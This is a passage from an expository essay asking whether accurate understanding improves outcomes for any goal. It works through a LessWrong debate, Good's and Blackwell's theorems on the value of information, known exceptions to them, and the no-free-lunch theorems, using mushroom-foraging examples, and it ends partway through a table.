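# Does accurate understanding of an environment improve outcomes whatever the goal?

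## What does it mean to say that understanding helps whatever the goal?

People often hold that an accurate understanding of the world helps someone get more of what they want, whether that is money, revenge or the survival of a rare orchid. Economists and statisticians study how much information is worth to someone making a decision. Computer scientists compare methods of searching for good solutions, biologists ask whether evolution rewards true perception, and philosophers ask how reasonable belief relates to reasonable action. These fields study different versions of the claim, and their results seem to conflict. Some theorems show that free information never lowers the expected success of an agent deciding alone, while the no-free-lunch theorems show that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems.

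Several members of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, ran into this conflict in a comment thread. One said that in an insane society a "rationalist" (their word for someone who tries to believe what is true and to act effectively on it) may be unable to "win", and should try to make the society sane instead. Another disagreed, saying that a rationalist would win more often than average even in societies whose values we would find insane. A third suspected that the no-free-lunch theorems would refute this claim as soon as anybody stated it precisely. This member reasoned that winning is an optimisation problem, in which each set of values yields its own function to minimise and rationalism is one search method among many. If all search methods do equally well on average over all such functions, then anyone who allows every possible set of values must give up the claim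 that rationalists win more. The third member called this argument hasty and expected it to have holes.

### A society that takes sides

The defender of rationalists answered with an example. A society promotes values 1, 2 and 7 through one mechanism and obstructs values 4, 9 and 13 through another, where 7 might stand for military honour and 9 for solitude. Person A is a rationalist who cares about 1, 4 and 9. Person B is not a rationalist and cares about 1, 2 and 7. B will probably do better, because the society promotes all three of B's values but only one of A's, and A has to struggle for the other two. The defender readily conceded that circumstances sometimes work against the rationalist.

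Now suppose person C shares A's values but lacks A's understanding. A should do better than C if understanding how the society promotes value 1 lets A get more of it, or if understanding how the society obstructs values 4 and 9 lets A lose less of them. As an invented example, suppose the society adds 2 points for each value it promotes and subtracts 2 for each value it obstructs, and understanding how it does so is worth 1 point per value.

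| | Cares about 1, 2, 7 | Cares about 1, 4, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not understand the society | 6 (person B) | −2 (person C) |
| Understands the society | 9 | 1 (person A) |

B beats A by 5 points. That gap combines an 8-point advantage from holding favoured values with a 3-point disadvantage from not understanding the society. Anyone who looked only at A and B would conclude that understanding is useless or worse. But within either column, understanding adds 3. (It does so because the example assumes it, so the table is no evidence that understanding helps. It only shows where to look for the effect.)

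Comparing A with C also makes it clear what "better" means, because both people score outcomes in the same way. To compare A with B, we would need a way to weigh solitude against military honour, and neither of them has one.

The defender then went too far, adding that A would also beat B in any society other than this one, unless B were a rationalist too. That can't be right, because a society that promotes 1, 2 and 7 and obstructs only 4 and 9 is a different society, and B does just as well there. The example supports the narrower claim that A beats C in one society after another.

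Another LessWrong commenter's rule is to compare rational and irrational versions of the same agent, since an irrational agent may have started out with bigger advantages. For the same reason, success in life is weak evidence of good reasoning. In *rationality and winning*, a LessWrong writer objects to having been misread as accepting "life success" as an important metric for rationality. Anyone who studies real people can usually observe only one version of each person, and has to estimate the other by statistics or experiment.

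The rule leaves open whether the informed version of the agent has to spend time or effort acquiring its knowledge. A commenter on *rationality and winning* complained that the forum's teaching relies on an idealised model that ignores limitations, with too little about how much computation different methods need. The commenter thought that, by default, we should expect most of that teaching not to make agents with limited computing power more effective. If A spends ten years studying the society while C spends them enjoying value 1, the 3 points may not make up for those years. "Understanding helps" can mean that having it is better than lacking it, or that acquiring it is worth the effort, and the second claim is much harder to defend.

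### Environment, goal and belief

The environment is whatever determines which outcomes follow from which actions. In the example, it is the society with its two mechanisms. A goal, or utility function, ranks or scores outcomes but doesn't specify how actions lead to them. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A prior is the probabilities an agent gives to the possible states of the world before seeing new evidence. Epistemic rationality is skill at forming accurate beliefs from the evidence one has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, describes instrumental rationality as the art of choosing actions that lead to outcomes one ranks higher.

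Expected utility connects beliefs to choices. For each action, the agent takes every possible state of the world, multiplies the state's probability by the score of the outcome that the action would bring about in that state, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the action in that state)

Suppose a forager finds mushrooms that may be edible or poisonous. Serving an edible one scores +1, serving a poisonous one scores −5, and leaving one in the wood scores 0. The forager believes that 90% of them are edible, so serving one has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and the forager serves it. In fact only 10% are edible, so the average result is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. The forager chose correctly given a badly mistaken belief. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would serve only the edible ones and average 0.1 per mushroom found.

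A poisoner's scores run the other way, with +1 for serving a poisonous mushroom and −5 for serving a harmless one. A poisoner who shares the forager's false belief that the mushrooms are mostly harmless serves none and scores 0. Being able to tell the mushrooms apart would raise the forager's average score from −4.4 to 0.1 and the poisoner's from 0 to 0.9. The same knowledge helps both of them even though their goals are opposed, which is what people mean when they say that understanding helps whatever the goal.

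An objective function, which is important to the LessWrong quarrel, maps actions directly to scores, with environment and goal already combined. For a forager holding a poisonous mushroom, serving it scores −5 and leaving it scores 0. A poisoner holding an edible mushroom has the same objective function. Someone who saw only those two scores could not tell whether the mushroom was poisonous or whether the cook was the forager or the poisoner.

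The objector had translated each set of values into an objective function of this kind and averaged over all of them. But the defender's rationalist knows something about the environment, namely how the society promotes some things and obstructs others. The defender tried to make this point in reply, saying that the objector might be right about choosing from a fixed list of options, such as picking the best restaurant in town, but that in most situations a person can learn the rules and exploit them. The defender's general advice was to "know the rules of the world you are in". The defender admitted that a more formal argument could probably change their mind.

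### Four readings of the claim

For a given agent, goal and environment, the gain is the agent's score with understanding minus its score without it. "Understanding helps whatever the goal" could mean any of the following.

1. Every goal: the gain is never negative, whichever goal the agent has.
2. On average: the gain is positive when one averages it over goals.
3. Most goals: the gain is positive for more than half of all goals.
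4. Worst case: the lowest score the agent gets with understanding, across all goals, is at least as high as the lowest score it gets without.

The every-goal reading, that understanding does no harm whatever the goal, is the strongest. If it holds, understanding also does no harm on average, for most goals, or in the worst case. But a single counterexample refutes it, and it can't be strengthened to say that understanding always improves outcomes, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes gains nothing from understanding.

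The every-goal reading also needs some limit on what counts as a goal. It can be true only if goals depend on what happens in the world, and not on what the agent knows or how knowing it feels. A reader who wants to reach the end of a detective novel without knowing who did it is worse off with an accurate summary. One LessWrong contributor recalled having been happiest before taking up rationality.

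Otherwise, odd goals are not a problem for the claim that understanding helps. In the same thread, someone imagined a person who values only the lives of people born within five miles of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The participants disagreed about whether such an arbitrary goal is irrational or merely one to oppose. The claim doesn't depend on the answer, because a person with this goal still needs to know who was born there and what is likely to kill them.

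The average reading is weaker than the every-goal reading, but its result depends on the units used to score each goal, and the choice of units has no meaning within any goal. Suppose that understanding raises the score by 1 point for each of two goals and lowers it by 3 points for a third. The average gain is −1/3. If we divide all the third goal's scores by ten, an agent with that goal still ranks every outcome and every gamble as before, so what it wants hasn't changed, but the average gain becomes about +0.57.

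Averaging over goals also requires weights, and choosing them isn't neutral either. One participant in the thread thought that a society bent on defeating death and reaching the stars was closer to winning than one absorbed in status games. The reply was that this judgement came from the participant's own values, and that somebody else could say the civilisation with the richest social hierarchy was winning. If every conceivable goal were given equal weight for the sake of neutrality, the average would mostly reflect goals that nobody has ever had, such as goals that score outcomes as if by rolling dice. People would learn little about their own prospects from a poor average over those.

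The most-goals reading avoids the problem of units because it depends only on whether each gain is positive. It still needs a way to count goals when there are infinitely many. It can also be true even if understanding is disastrous for agents with a minority of goals. In the three-goal case, understanding helps with two of the goals, but the agent with the third still loses.

The worst-case reading suits someone who must prepare for goals or circumstances they can't predict, and it can be true when all the other readings are false. Suppose an agent scores 2, 2 and 2 on three goals with understanding, and 1, 10 and 10 without it. Understanding raises the worst score from 1 to 2, but it lowers the average from 7 to 2 and makes the agent do worse on two of the three goals.

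One can also read the claim in the same four ways by fixing the goal and varying the environment, and this explains a good deal of the LessWrong disagreement. The defender kept a person's values fixed, varied the society, and counted wins, while the objector varied the values and took an average. Both could be right, because a rationalist could win more often than others in most societies that exist and still do no better than them on average over every conceivable set of values.

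The readings give little information about the size of the gain beyond its average. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* argues that rationality is particularly helpful for problems we don't yet know how to solve. A company founder has to outperform many competitors, so common wisdom isn't enough, and the founder has to keep modelling the world and admitting mistakes. Where common wisdom is enough, a person can copy what everybody does and get nearly the same result without knowing why it works. Understanding could help both people, but the gain for the one who copies could be far too small to notice.

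### Why "rational" cannot just mean "whatever wins"

The objector also noted that the claim could be rescued by defining rationalism as whichever strategy does best in the situation at hand. Rationalists would then win everywhere, for every goal, but saying so would be as uninformative as saying that the fastest runner finishes first. A gambler who picked lottery numbers from family birthdays and hit the jackpot would have been rational to do it. We would learn nothing about whether accurate beliefs help, because accuracy would no longer be part of the definition.

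The slogan "rationality is systematized winning" makes this mistake easy to make, though it was a sensible warning to people who judged their thinking by how unemotional or scholarly it looked and lost sight of whether it helped them achieve their goals. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* treats the short form, "rationality is winning", as a trap when people use it as a definition.

A natural repair is to replace winning with expected winning. In the discussion of *rationality is systematized winning*, one reader insisted that a rational agent maximises its expected performance given what it knows, and that its actual performance also depends on things like how malicious the environment is and how good its priors are. Another reader objected that this lets people say their expected performance was great after their plans fail, as failed trading companies do when they blame the market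 for doing something it should never have done. The forager example shows that both readers have a point. Serving the mushroom was the best choice by the forager's own probabilities, yet it averaged −4.4. If success is measured by the agent's own expectations, then everyone who maximises expected utility succeeds, however false their beliefs, and the claim is empty again.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) write in *Winning isn't enough* that AI safety researchers commonly feel one should choose between norms of rationality by checking which of them win. People apply this test even to the choice between causal, evidential and logical decision theory, which are rival accounts of what it means for one action to be better than another. But checking which norms win requires a view about which problems the agent will face and how likely each one is. Forming that view already takes norms of belief,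 so an appeal to winning can't supply all the norms from scratch.

To test the claim, we have to measure accuracy without reference to the goal, and success by what happens over many tries. Accuracy is easier to measure. A standard method takes the probability that someone gave to an event, subtracts it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference, so lower scores are better. Over the whole wood, the forager's forecast that each mushroom is 90% likely to be edible gets an average score of 0.73, while a forecast of 10% gets 0.09. These scores are the same whether a forager or a poisoner makes the forecast, so we still have to test whether a more accurate forager eats better, or a more accurate poisoner poisons more people.

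## When is more information worth having for every goal?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that anyone who maximises expected utility should look at free evidence before deciding, whatever their goal. The evidence never lowers the expected utility of the decision, and raises it only if some possible finding would change the choice. For example, a free test of a mushroom is useful to a cook only if some result would change whether they serve it.

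Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the puzzle's history. Suppose we are thinking of betting on a horse. We could work out its probability of winning using only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or using that fact and everything else we know about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so why should we base our bet on the second? Good answered that doing so has the higher expected utility.

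### Good's proof

The forager from the last section believes that 90% of the mushrooms are edible, and scores +1 for each edible one served and −5 for each poisonous one. Suppose the forager can cut each mushroom with no penalty to see whether its flesh turns blue, and believes that 80% of poisonous mushrooms turn blue but only 10% of edible ones do.

| | Edible | Poisonous | Expected score from serving |
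|---|---|---|---|
| Turns blue | 9% | 8% | 0.09 − 0.40 = −0.31 |
| Stays white | 81% | 2% | 0.81 − 0.10 = 0.71 |
| All mushrooms | 90% | 10% | 0.40 |

Without the test, the forager serves everything and expects 0.40 per mushroom. With it, the forager serves only the white ones and expects 0.71. The value of the information is the difference, 0.31.

The general proof follows the same steps in symbols. P(s) is the prior probability of state s, P(e | s) is the probability of signal e in that state, and U(a, s) is the utility of action a in that state.

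1. An agent without the evidence has to pick one action for all cases, and gets max over a of Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).
2. Exactly one signal will occur, so we can divide each state's probability among the signals. The agent's expected utility is then max over a of Σₑ Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) U(a, s). In the table, this step recovers the bottom row by adding the two rows above it.
3. An agent with the evidence sees e, updates by Bayes' rule to P(s | e), and picks the best action for those probabilities. Beforehand, this is worth Σₑ P(e) × max over a of Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s). Since P(e) P(s | e) equals P(s) P(e | s), it comes to Σₑ max over a of Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) U(a, s).
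4. The expressions in steps 2 and 3 differ only in whether the agent maximises before or after adding up the signals. The informed agent could use the uninformed agent's action after every signal and get the same total. Choosing the best action for each signal separately can't give less.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. Giving each US state the tax regime that maximises net income there produces at least as much total net income as imposing a single regime on all fifty.

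The two totals are equal when one action is best, or tied for best, after every signal, as in the poisoner's case. With the forager's two scores swapped, the poisoner has to be at least five-sixths sure that a mushroom is poisonous before serving it. If the poisoner shares the forager's probabilities, a blue mushroom is only 47% likely to be poisonous, so the poisoner serves nothing whatever the colour, and the test is worth 0.

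The proof holds for any U that depends only on the action and the state, not on what the agent knows. So it establishes the every-goal reading for free evidence, if the agent meets Good's other assumptions. For example, the test helps the forager and doesn't harm the poisoner.

### Expected by whom?

Good's theorem is about the agent's own expectation, calculated from its prior before it sees the evidence. A particular finding can still leave the agent worse off. Of every 100 mushrooms, the forager expects 17 to turn blue and leaves those in the wood. Leaving the eight poisonous ones saves 40 points, but leaving the nine edible ones loses 9 points, and the forager would have done better on each of those nine without looking.

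A false prior causes more serious trouble. Suppose that 90% of the mushrooms really are edible, but in this wood 80% of the edible ones turn blue, against 10% of the poisonous ones. A forager who serves everything averages 0.40. A forager who trusts the test serves only white mushrooms, which make up 27% of the total (18% edible and 9% poisonous), and averages 0.18 − 0.45 = −0.27. The forager expected the test to raise the average to 0.71, but it lowered the average from 0.40 to −0.27. Good's theorem still holds, because it concerns only what the forager had reason to expect.

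Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had already dealt with both kinds of expectation in 1931. Torsell reconstructs two arguments from her paper, both about someone who makes a series of bets. The first assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of the events, and shows that a bettor with more evidence will in fact gain at least as much as one with less. The second drops that assumption and shows only that the bettor's expected gains are at least as large with more evidence. To argue from Good's theorem that understanding improves outcomes, one needs something like Hosiasson's first assumption, because the agent must be roughly right about what the signals mean. A later section discusses how large its errors can be.

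### Comparing two sources

Good compared having a piece of evidence with not having it, but people more often have to choose between sources, such as two medical tests or two advisers. The mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one source is at least as good as another for everybody.

An experiment, in Blackwell's sense, is a source of signals described by the probability of each signal in each state of the world. Adding noise that doesn't depend on the state produces a garbling of the experiment. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example with two states. The original experiment has three possible signals, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the second. Suppose a messenger reports "one" for the first signal and "two" for the third, and tosses a coin to choose between them for the middle signal. The report "one"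 then has probability 0.75 in the first state and 0.25 in the second. Nobody can recover the original experiment from these reports alone, because if the states are equally likely, the original first signal makes the first state 86% likely, whereas the report "one" makes it only 75% likely, and further noise could only move that figure towards 50%.

By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment yields at least as much expected utility as another, for every prior and every utility function, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. A garbling is an experiment whose results can be simulated from the other's results without further information about the environment. Running no experiment is a garbling of any experiment, so Good's theorem follows as a special case.

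A garbling of an experiment can't be better than the experiment itself, because whoever has the original can add the noise themselves and then do whatever they would have done with the garbled version. They may also find a better use for the original.

The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it for two states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and for the general case in 1953. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves it for any finite number of states using an imaginary game. Suppose the first experiment does at least as well as the second in every decision. A challenger chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each combination of a state and a signal from the second experiment. A defender chooses how to garble the first experiment into the same set of signals. All states are equally likely, and the challenger's payoff is the expected loss under the garbled first experiment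 minus that under the second.

If the defender could see the losses before choosing, the challenger could never win more than zero, because by assumption the first experiment does at least as well whatever the losses are. Games of this kind have an equilibrium, so some single garbling keeps the challenger at zero or below against every choice of losses. Suppose this garbled version differed from the second experiment. Then, because each state's probabilities add up to 1, some signal would be more probable in some state under the garbled version than under the second experiment. The challenger could put a loss of 1 on that signal in that state and 0 everywhere else, and win more than zero. So the two must be identical, and the second experiment is a garbling of the first.

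### Most sources can't be ranked for every goal

Often neither experiment is a garbling of the other, and which is better then depends on the goal. Suppose three states, A, B and C, are equally likely. One test reveals whether A holds, and another reveals whether C holds. The table gives the probability of answering correctly.

| | Asked whether A holds | Asked whether C holds |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 2/3 | 2/3 |
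| Test for A | 1 | 2/3 |
| Test for C | 2/3 | 1 |

Someone who has to say whether A holds, but can only test for C, will know that A is false when C holds, which happens 1/3 of the time. Otherwise, A and B are equally likely. They are right with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which they could match without the test by always saying that A is false.

Blackwell's condition leads to the same conclusion without referring to goals. The test for A has the same result in B and in C, so no garbling of it can distinguish B from C. The test for C does distinguish them, so it is not a garbling of the test for A. By the same reasoning, the test for A is not a garbling of the test for C.

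Learning more is good for every goal if one keeps everything one already knew. Exchanging one piece of knowledge for another can help with some goals and hurt others. For example, two people who have each studied a society for ten years may know the same amount about it without either being better placed than the other to pursue every goal.

Even an excellent source can fail to dominate a poor one. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) compares a yes-or-no signal that is right with some fixed probability below 1 to a measurement with bell-curve noise. The yes-or-no signal never dominates the measurement, however noisy the measurement is, because the measurement occasionally gives a reading so extreme that it leaves hardly any doubt. Such readings matter to agents who, like the poisoner, act only when they are nearly certain.

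A weaker condition than Blackwell's can rank more sources. In *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, Chen (2025) argues that with more than two states, Blackwell's condition is so strict that it can fail even when one experiment seems plainly more informative. Chen's weaker condition ranks one experiment at least as high as another exactly when the first does at least as well in every decision between two actions. It still can't rank the tests for A and C, because "Does A hold?" and "Does C hold?" are both two-action decisions, and each test does better on one of them.

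Repetition also helps. Tamuz considers two states, each with its own single best action. As an agent repeats an experiment, the chance of choosing wrongly shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the experiment and not on the decision. The experiment with the faster rate therefore eventually does better in every such decision, although the number of repetitions needed varies with the decision. However, repeating a test that only shows whether the state is A will never distinguish B from C.

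### Evidence that the agent will misuse

Good assumed that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, and that it knows this in advance. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes three agents who don't meet these assumptions and should refuse even free information. A prisoner expects a worm in the brain to make them believe the opposite of whatever the evidence shows. A compulsive loser draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst action. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless.

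The theorem can also fail for more ordinary people. Ahmed and Salow report that the economist John Geanakoplos traced such failures to taking signals at face value, forgetfulness, wishful thinking, stubbornness and lack of imagination.

The usual defence is that the agent in these cases mishandles the evidence. Skyrms also shows that the theorem requires only that an agent's present and future probabilities fit together. Suppose you think that tomorrow you might be 70% confident of rain. Your probability of rain today, assuming you will be that confident, should also be 70%. Whenever this condition holds, free learning never lowers your expected utility. The learning can come from a half-seen shape or from thinking harder, as well as from a definite statement. Ulysses fails the condition because he considers the rocks dangerous even assuming he will come to think them safe.

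Ahmed and Salow describe a harder case, in which the agent has none of the imperfections Geanakoplos describes. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. If you glance at it, you can tell the hand's position only to within one step either way, so if it is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or the same for even. Without looking, you would expect to lose 10 cents on either bet, so you buy neither. If you look when the hand is at 53, two of the three possible positions are even, so "even" seems 67% likely. You buy that bet and lose 60 cents. If the hand is at an even number, you bet on odd and also lose. You know before you look that this will happen, so you should refuse the glance even though it is free.

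The problem arises because the possible findings overlap. In Good's proof exactly one signal occurs, and an agent who knows how the signals arise can tell which one it was. Here, if you could tell that your evidence was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53, since only that position produces this evidence.

Some defenders of the theorem hold that people can always tell what their evidence is, and conclude that Ahmed and Salow have misdescribed the glance. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on a disputed theory of perception. Juan Comesaña and Stewart Cohen's alternative model of such evidence would rescue the theorem, though other philosophers criticise the model. Another objection is that a real glance would leave you more confident of the middle position. If you gave 53 a probability of 0.8 and its neighbours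 0.1 each, you would buy the right bet.

The glance contains useful information even as Ahmed and Salow describe it. If you could commit beforehand to buying whichever bet looked worse, you would win 40 cents every time. You lose because of how you will respond to the glance. The prisoner and Ulysses have the same problem, except that here you respond by the standard rules.

### When the choice is itself evidence

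The proof assumes that the probability of each state is the same whichever action the agent takes. This assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, where you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Suppose she is right 90% of the time. Skyrms adds that you are offered a free look inside the opaque box and warned that the predictor is just as accurate about people who look.

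Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good the news of taking it would be. By that standard, taking only the opaque box without looking is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. But an evidential agent who has looked will take both boxes whatever it sees, because it then knows what the opaque box holds and taking both adds $1,000. An agent that expects to take both should also expect the predictor to have left the opaque box empty, so looking is worth only 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, and the agent chooses not to look even though looking is free.

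Causal decision theorists reply that an action should be rated by what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now changes what is in the box, so a causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and looking doesn't leave it worse off. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory as long as the evidence is free and bears only on which state obtains, not on what an action would do in a given state. An evidential agent can answer that people who refuse to look tend to leave with more money, so the case doesn't settle the dispute between the two theories.

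Ahmed and Salow propose different advice, meant to work in such cases, which is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is then rational only when it is a way of doing that. The forager's test qualifies because the forager serves white mushrooms and leaves blue ones. Looking into the box doesn't qualify because the agent will take both boxes whatever it sees.

### Caution about risk and about unknown probabilities

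Many people reject expected utility as a guide to risky choices. Suppose you hold one of 100 lottery tickets and must choose a prize scheme.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe scheme | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky scheme | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Many people prefer the safe scheme, but many of the same people prefer the risky one if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either scheme. An expected-utility maximiser can't have both preferences, because in each case those 89 tickets pay the same under both schemes.

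Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows both. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains that the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability and each dollar is worth one unit, the safe scheme scores 1,000 and the risky scheme scores 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1.

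Now someone offers to tell you for free whether your ticket is between 1 and 11. If it is, the risky scheme scores (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and you switch to it. If it isn't, the schemes are identical. Finding out first therefore amounts to taking the risky scheme, which you currently rate at 990.1, so you would give up almost $10 to stay ignorant. Buchak argues that relevant evidence nearly always carries some risk of leading the agent to a worse action, as it would here if you held ticket 1. For expected-utility maximisers, the possible benefit always outweighs that risk, but for an agent who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, it may not.

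A defender of Good can treat this as a reason to reject risk-weighting. The economist Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that the problem affects every theory that lets prizes common to both options influence the choice between them. An agent can also avoid the problem by choosing the safe scheme now and sticking to it whatever they learn. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that this rescues the theorem but call the rescue somewhat trivial, since an agent who ignores the evidence can't be hurt by it. Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence might be practically rational but still a failing in someone who wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that a risk-avoiding agent who cares only about accuracy may also have reason to avoid evidence.

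Imprecise probabilities cause similar trouble. Good raised the worry himself in 1974, and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele discussed it at length in 2016. Suppose you have no idea whether an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous, so you give that the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. A fair coin has landed out of sight, and you can take a bet that wins 3 points on heads and loses 1 on tails. Its expected value is 1 point, so you would take it. Before you do, a friend who knows how the coin landed and whether the mushroom is poisonous offers to tell you whether they "match", meaning heads with poisonous or tails with edible. If they match, the coin shows heads exactly when the mushroom is poisonous, so your probability for heads also spreads out to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if they don't match. If you judge bets by the worst probability in the range, you would now refuse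 this one, so either answer lowers your expected gain from 1 point to 0.

One reply is to insist on precise probabilities. Someone who thinks the mushroom is 70% likely to be poisonous takes the bet after either answer and loses nothing by asking. Other replies are to drop the worst-case rule or to commit to the bet before asking.

In *Value of Partial Information*, Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) model people who know only some of the relevant probabilities. They find that information can have negative value for these people, depending on their attitude to ambiguity. For a broad class of such people, they derive a counterpart of Blackwell's theorem, using a new definition of "more informative" that matches his when all the probabilities are known. They also cite an experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023) in which most of the ambiguity-averse participants put a negative value on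 information.

### Infinitely many signals

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld are known for a stranger exception, which depends on relaxing a rule of standard probability theory. Under that rule, the probability that one of infinitely many exclusive possibilities occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some theorists require this only for finitely many possibilities, which allows a "fair lottery" over all the whole numbers, where each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to come up.

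Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they toss a second coin until it lands heads and write down the number of tosses. If the first coin lands tails, they write down a number drawn from the fair lottery. You can look at the number before deciding whether to take a bet that wins 1 point if the first coin landed heads and loses 5 if it landed tails. Without looking, you refuse the bet because its expected value is −2. If you look, you become certain of heads and take the bet whatever the number is, because every number has a positive probability on heads and zero probability on tails. By your own prior, looking therefore lowers your expected score from 0 to −2.

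Good's proof fails here at step 2. Tails has probability 1/2, but each number's share of that probability is 0, and the zeros don't add up to 1/2.

Defenders can rule out the fair lottery. Skyrms assumes the standard rule, and points out that anyone who breaks it will accept infinitely many bets that each look fair or favourable but together guarantee a loss. In any case, the problem can't arise with finitely many signals, and a real thermometer or questionnaire can give only finitely many results.

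### The price of evidence

A much more ordinary exception is evidence that takes money or time to gather, or that means giving up another opportunity. Good's theorem doesn't cover such evidence, and it also assumes that looking doesn't change what the agent is looking at. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is.

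Defenders of the theorem don't treat the resources used to get information as counterexamples, because the value of information is also the most that is worth giving up for it. If testing a mushroom simply deducts points from the score, the forager should give up as many as 0.31 points for the test, but the poisoner should give up none, so a test that deducts any points isn't worth having for every goal. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that gathering and processing evidence almost always uses resources, if only time and energy.

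Gathering evidence can leave someone worse off overall, even when each piece is free. Skyrms imagines a person who can always get one more free piece of information and put off deciding a little longer. If they accept every offer, they never act. Good's theorem seems to justify each step, but it assumes that a decision follows the evidence, and this person never makes one.

How much someone gives up by learning also depends on their goal. Ten years spent studying a society could be worthwhile for a hermit who wants only solitude, but not for someone who was already getting most of what they wanted.

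## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The forager in the last section gained from cutting a mushroom open only because they already believed that poisonous ones were more likely to turn blue. The no-free-lunch theorems describe what happens to someone with no such beliefs. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods of searching for a good option perform equally well on average over all possible problems. If a method beats random guessing on some problems, it does worse on average over the rest. The LessWrong objector was relying on this result.

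The theorems concern a search through a finite list of options. An objective function, unknown to the searcher, gives each option one of finitely many scores. The searcher tries one option at a time, sees its score, and can use all the scores so far to decide what to try next. Performance depends only on the sequence of scores seen, so it could be the best score in ten trials or the number of trials needed to reach the top score, but not computing time. Many popular search programs fit this description, including genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates from earlier ones. Wolpert and Macready exclude programs that use a problem's internal structure, for example by scoring partial solutions.

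The theorem also assumes that the searcher never tries the same option twice. A program that repeats options can do worse than random search, but it can avoid repeats by keeping a record of what it has tried.

### Counting the possible woods

Suppose the forager has four spots to search. A spot scores 1 if mushrooms grow there and 0 if they don't. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible woods, and each is an objective function. Igel and Toussaint list all 16 functions from four points to {0, 1} as an example in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The functions are grouped below by how many spots score 1.

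| Spots scoring 1 | Number of functions | Average trials to find a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none to find |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The averages come from a formula given by Igel and Toussaint: (number of options + 1)/(number of best options + 1). When one spot in four scores 1, the average is (4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2.5. Whatever order the forager searches in, the mushrooms are at the first spot tried in one of the four woods, at the second in another, and so on, so the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5.

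The theorem itself follows from counting.

1. The forager has to choose the first spot before seeing any scores. Whichever spot it is, 8 of the 16 functions have a 1 there and 8 have a 0.
2. The first score leaves 8 possible functions. The forager can use that score to choose the next spot, but whichever of the three remaining spots they pick, 4 of the 8 functions have a 1 there and 4 have a 0.
3. The same thing happens at every later trial, so 4 functions remain after two scores, 2 after three and 1 after four.

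Every sequence of m scores therefore comes from exactly 2^(4−m) functions, however the forager chooses. With |X| options and |Y| possible scores, the number is |Y|^(|X|−m). For any two methods a and b, and any sequence d of m scores, this means that

Σ over f of P(d | f, m, a) = Σ over f of P(d | f, m, b)

Since performance depends only on the sequence of scores, every method reaches any given level of performance on the same number of functions. Averaged over all the functions, always walking uphill finds the highest hill no sooner than always walking downhill. The result also covers methods that choose partly at random. Wolpert and Macready prove a similar theorem for problems that change during the search, averaged over all the ways they could change.

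This is consistent with Good. If all 16 woods are equally likely, the score at one spot carries no information about the score at any other, so seeing it does no harm but doesn't help decide where to look next.

### One method can still win most of the time

The theorem says that any two search methods that never repeat a check perform equally well on average across all possible problems. People often paraphrase this as saying that any method loses to another on as many problems as it wins, but the wins and losses need not be equal in number. Suppose exactly one of four spots has mushrooms, and two foragers search in fixed orders. The first checks spots 1, 2, 3, 4, and the second checks 2, 3, 4, 1. If the mushrooms are in spot 1, the first forager finds them three checks sooner. If they are in any other spot, the second finds them one check sooner. The second forager therefore wins in three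 of the four cases, yet both take 2.5 checks on average.

| Mushrooms at | Trials in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Trials in the order 2, 3, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spot 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Spot 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Spot 3 | 3 | 2 |
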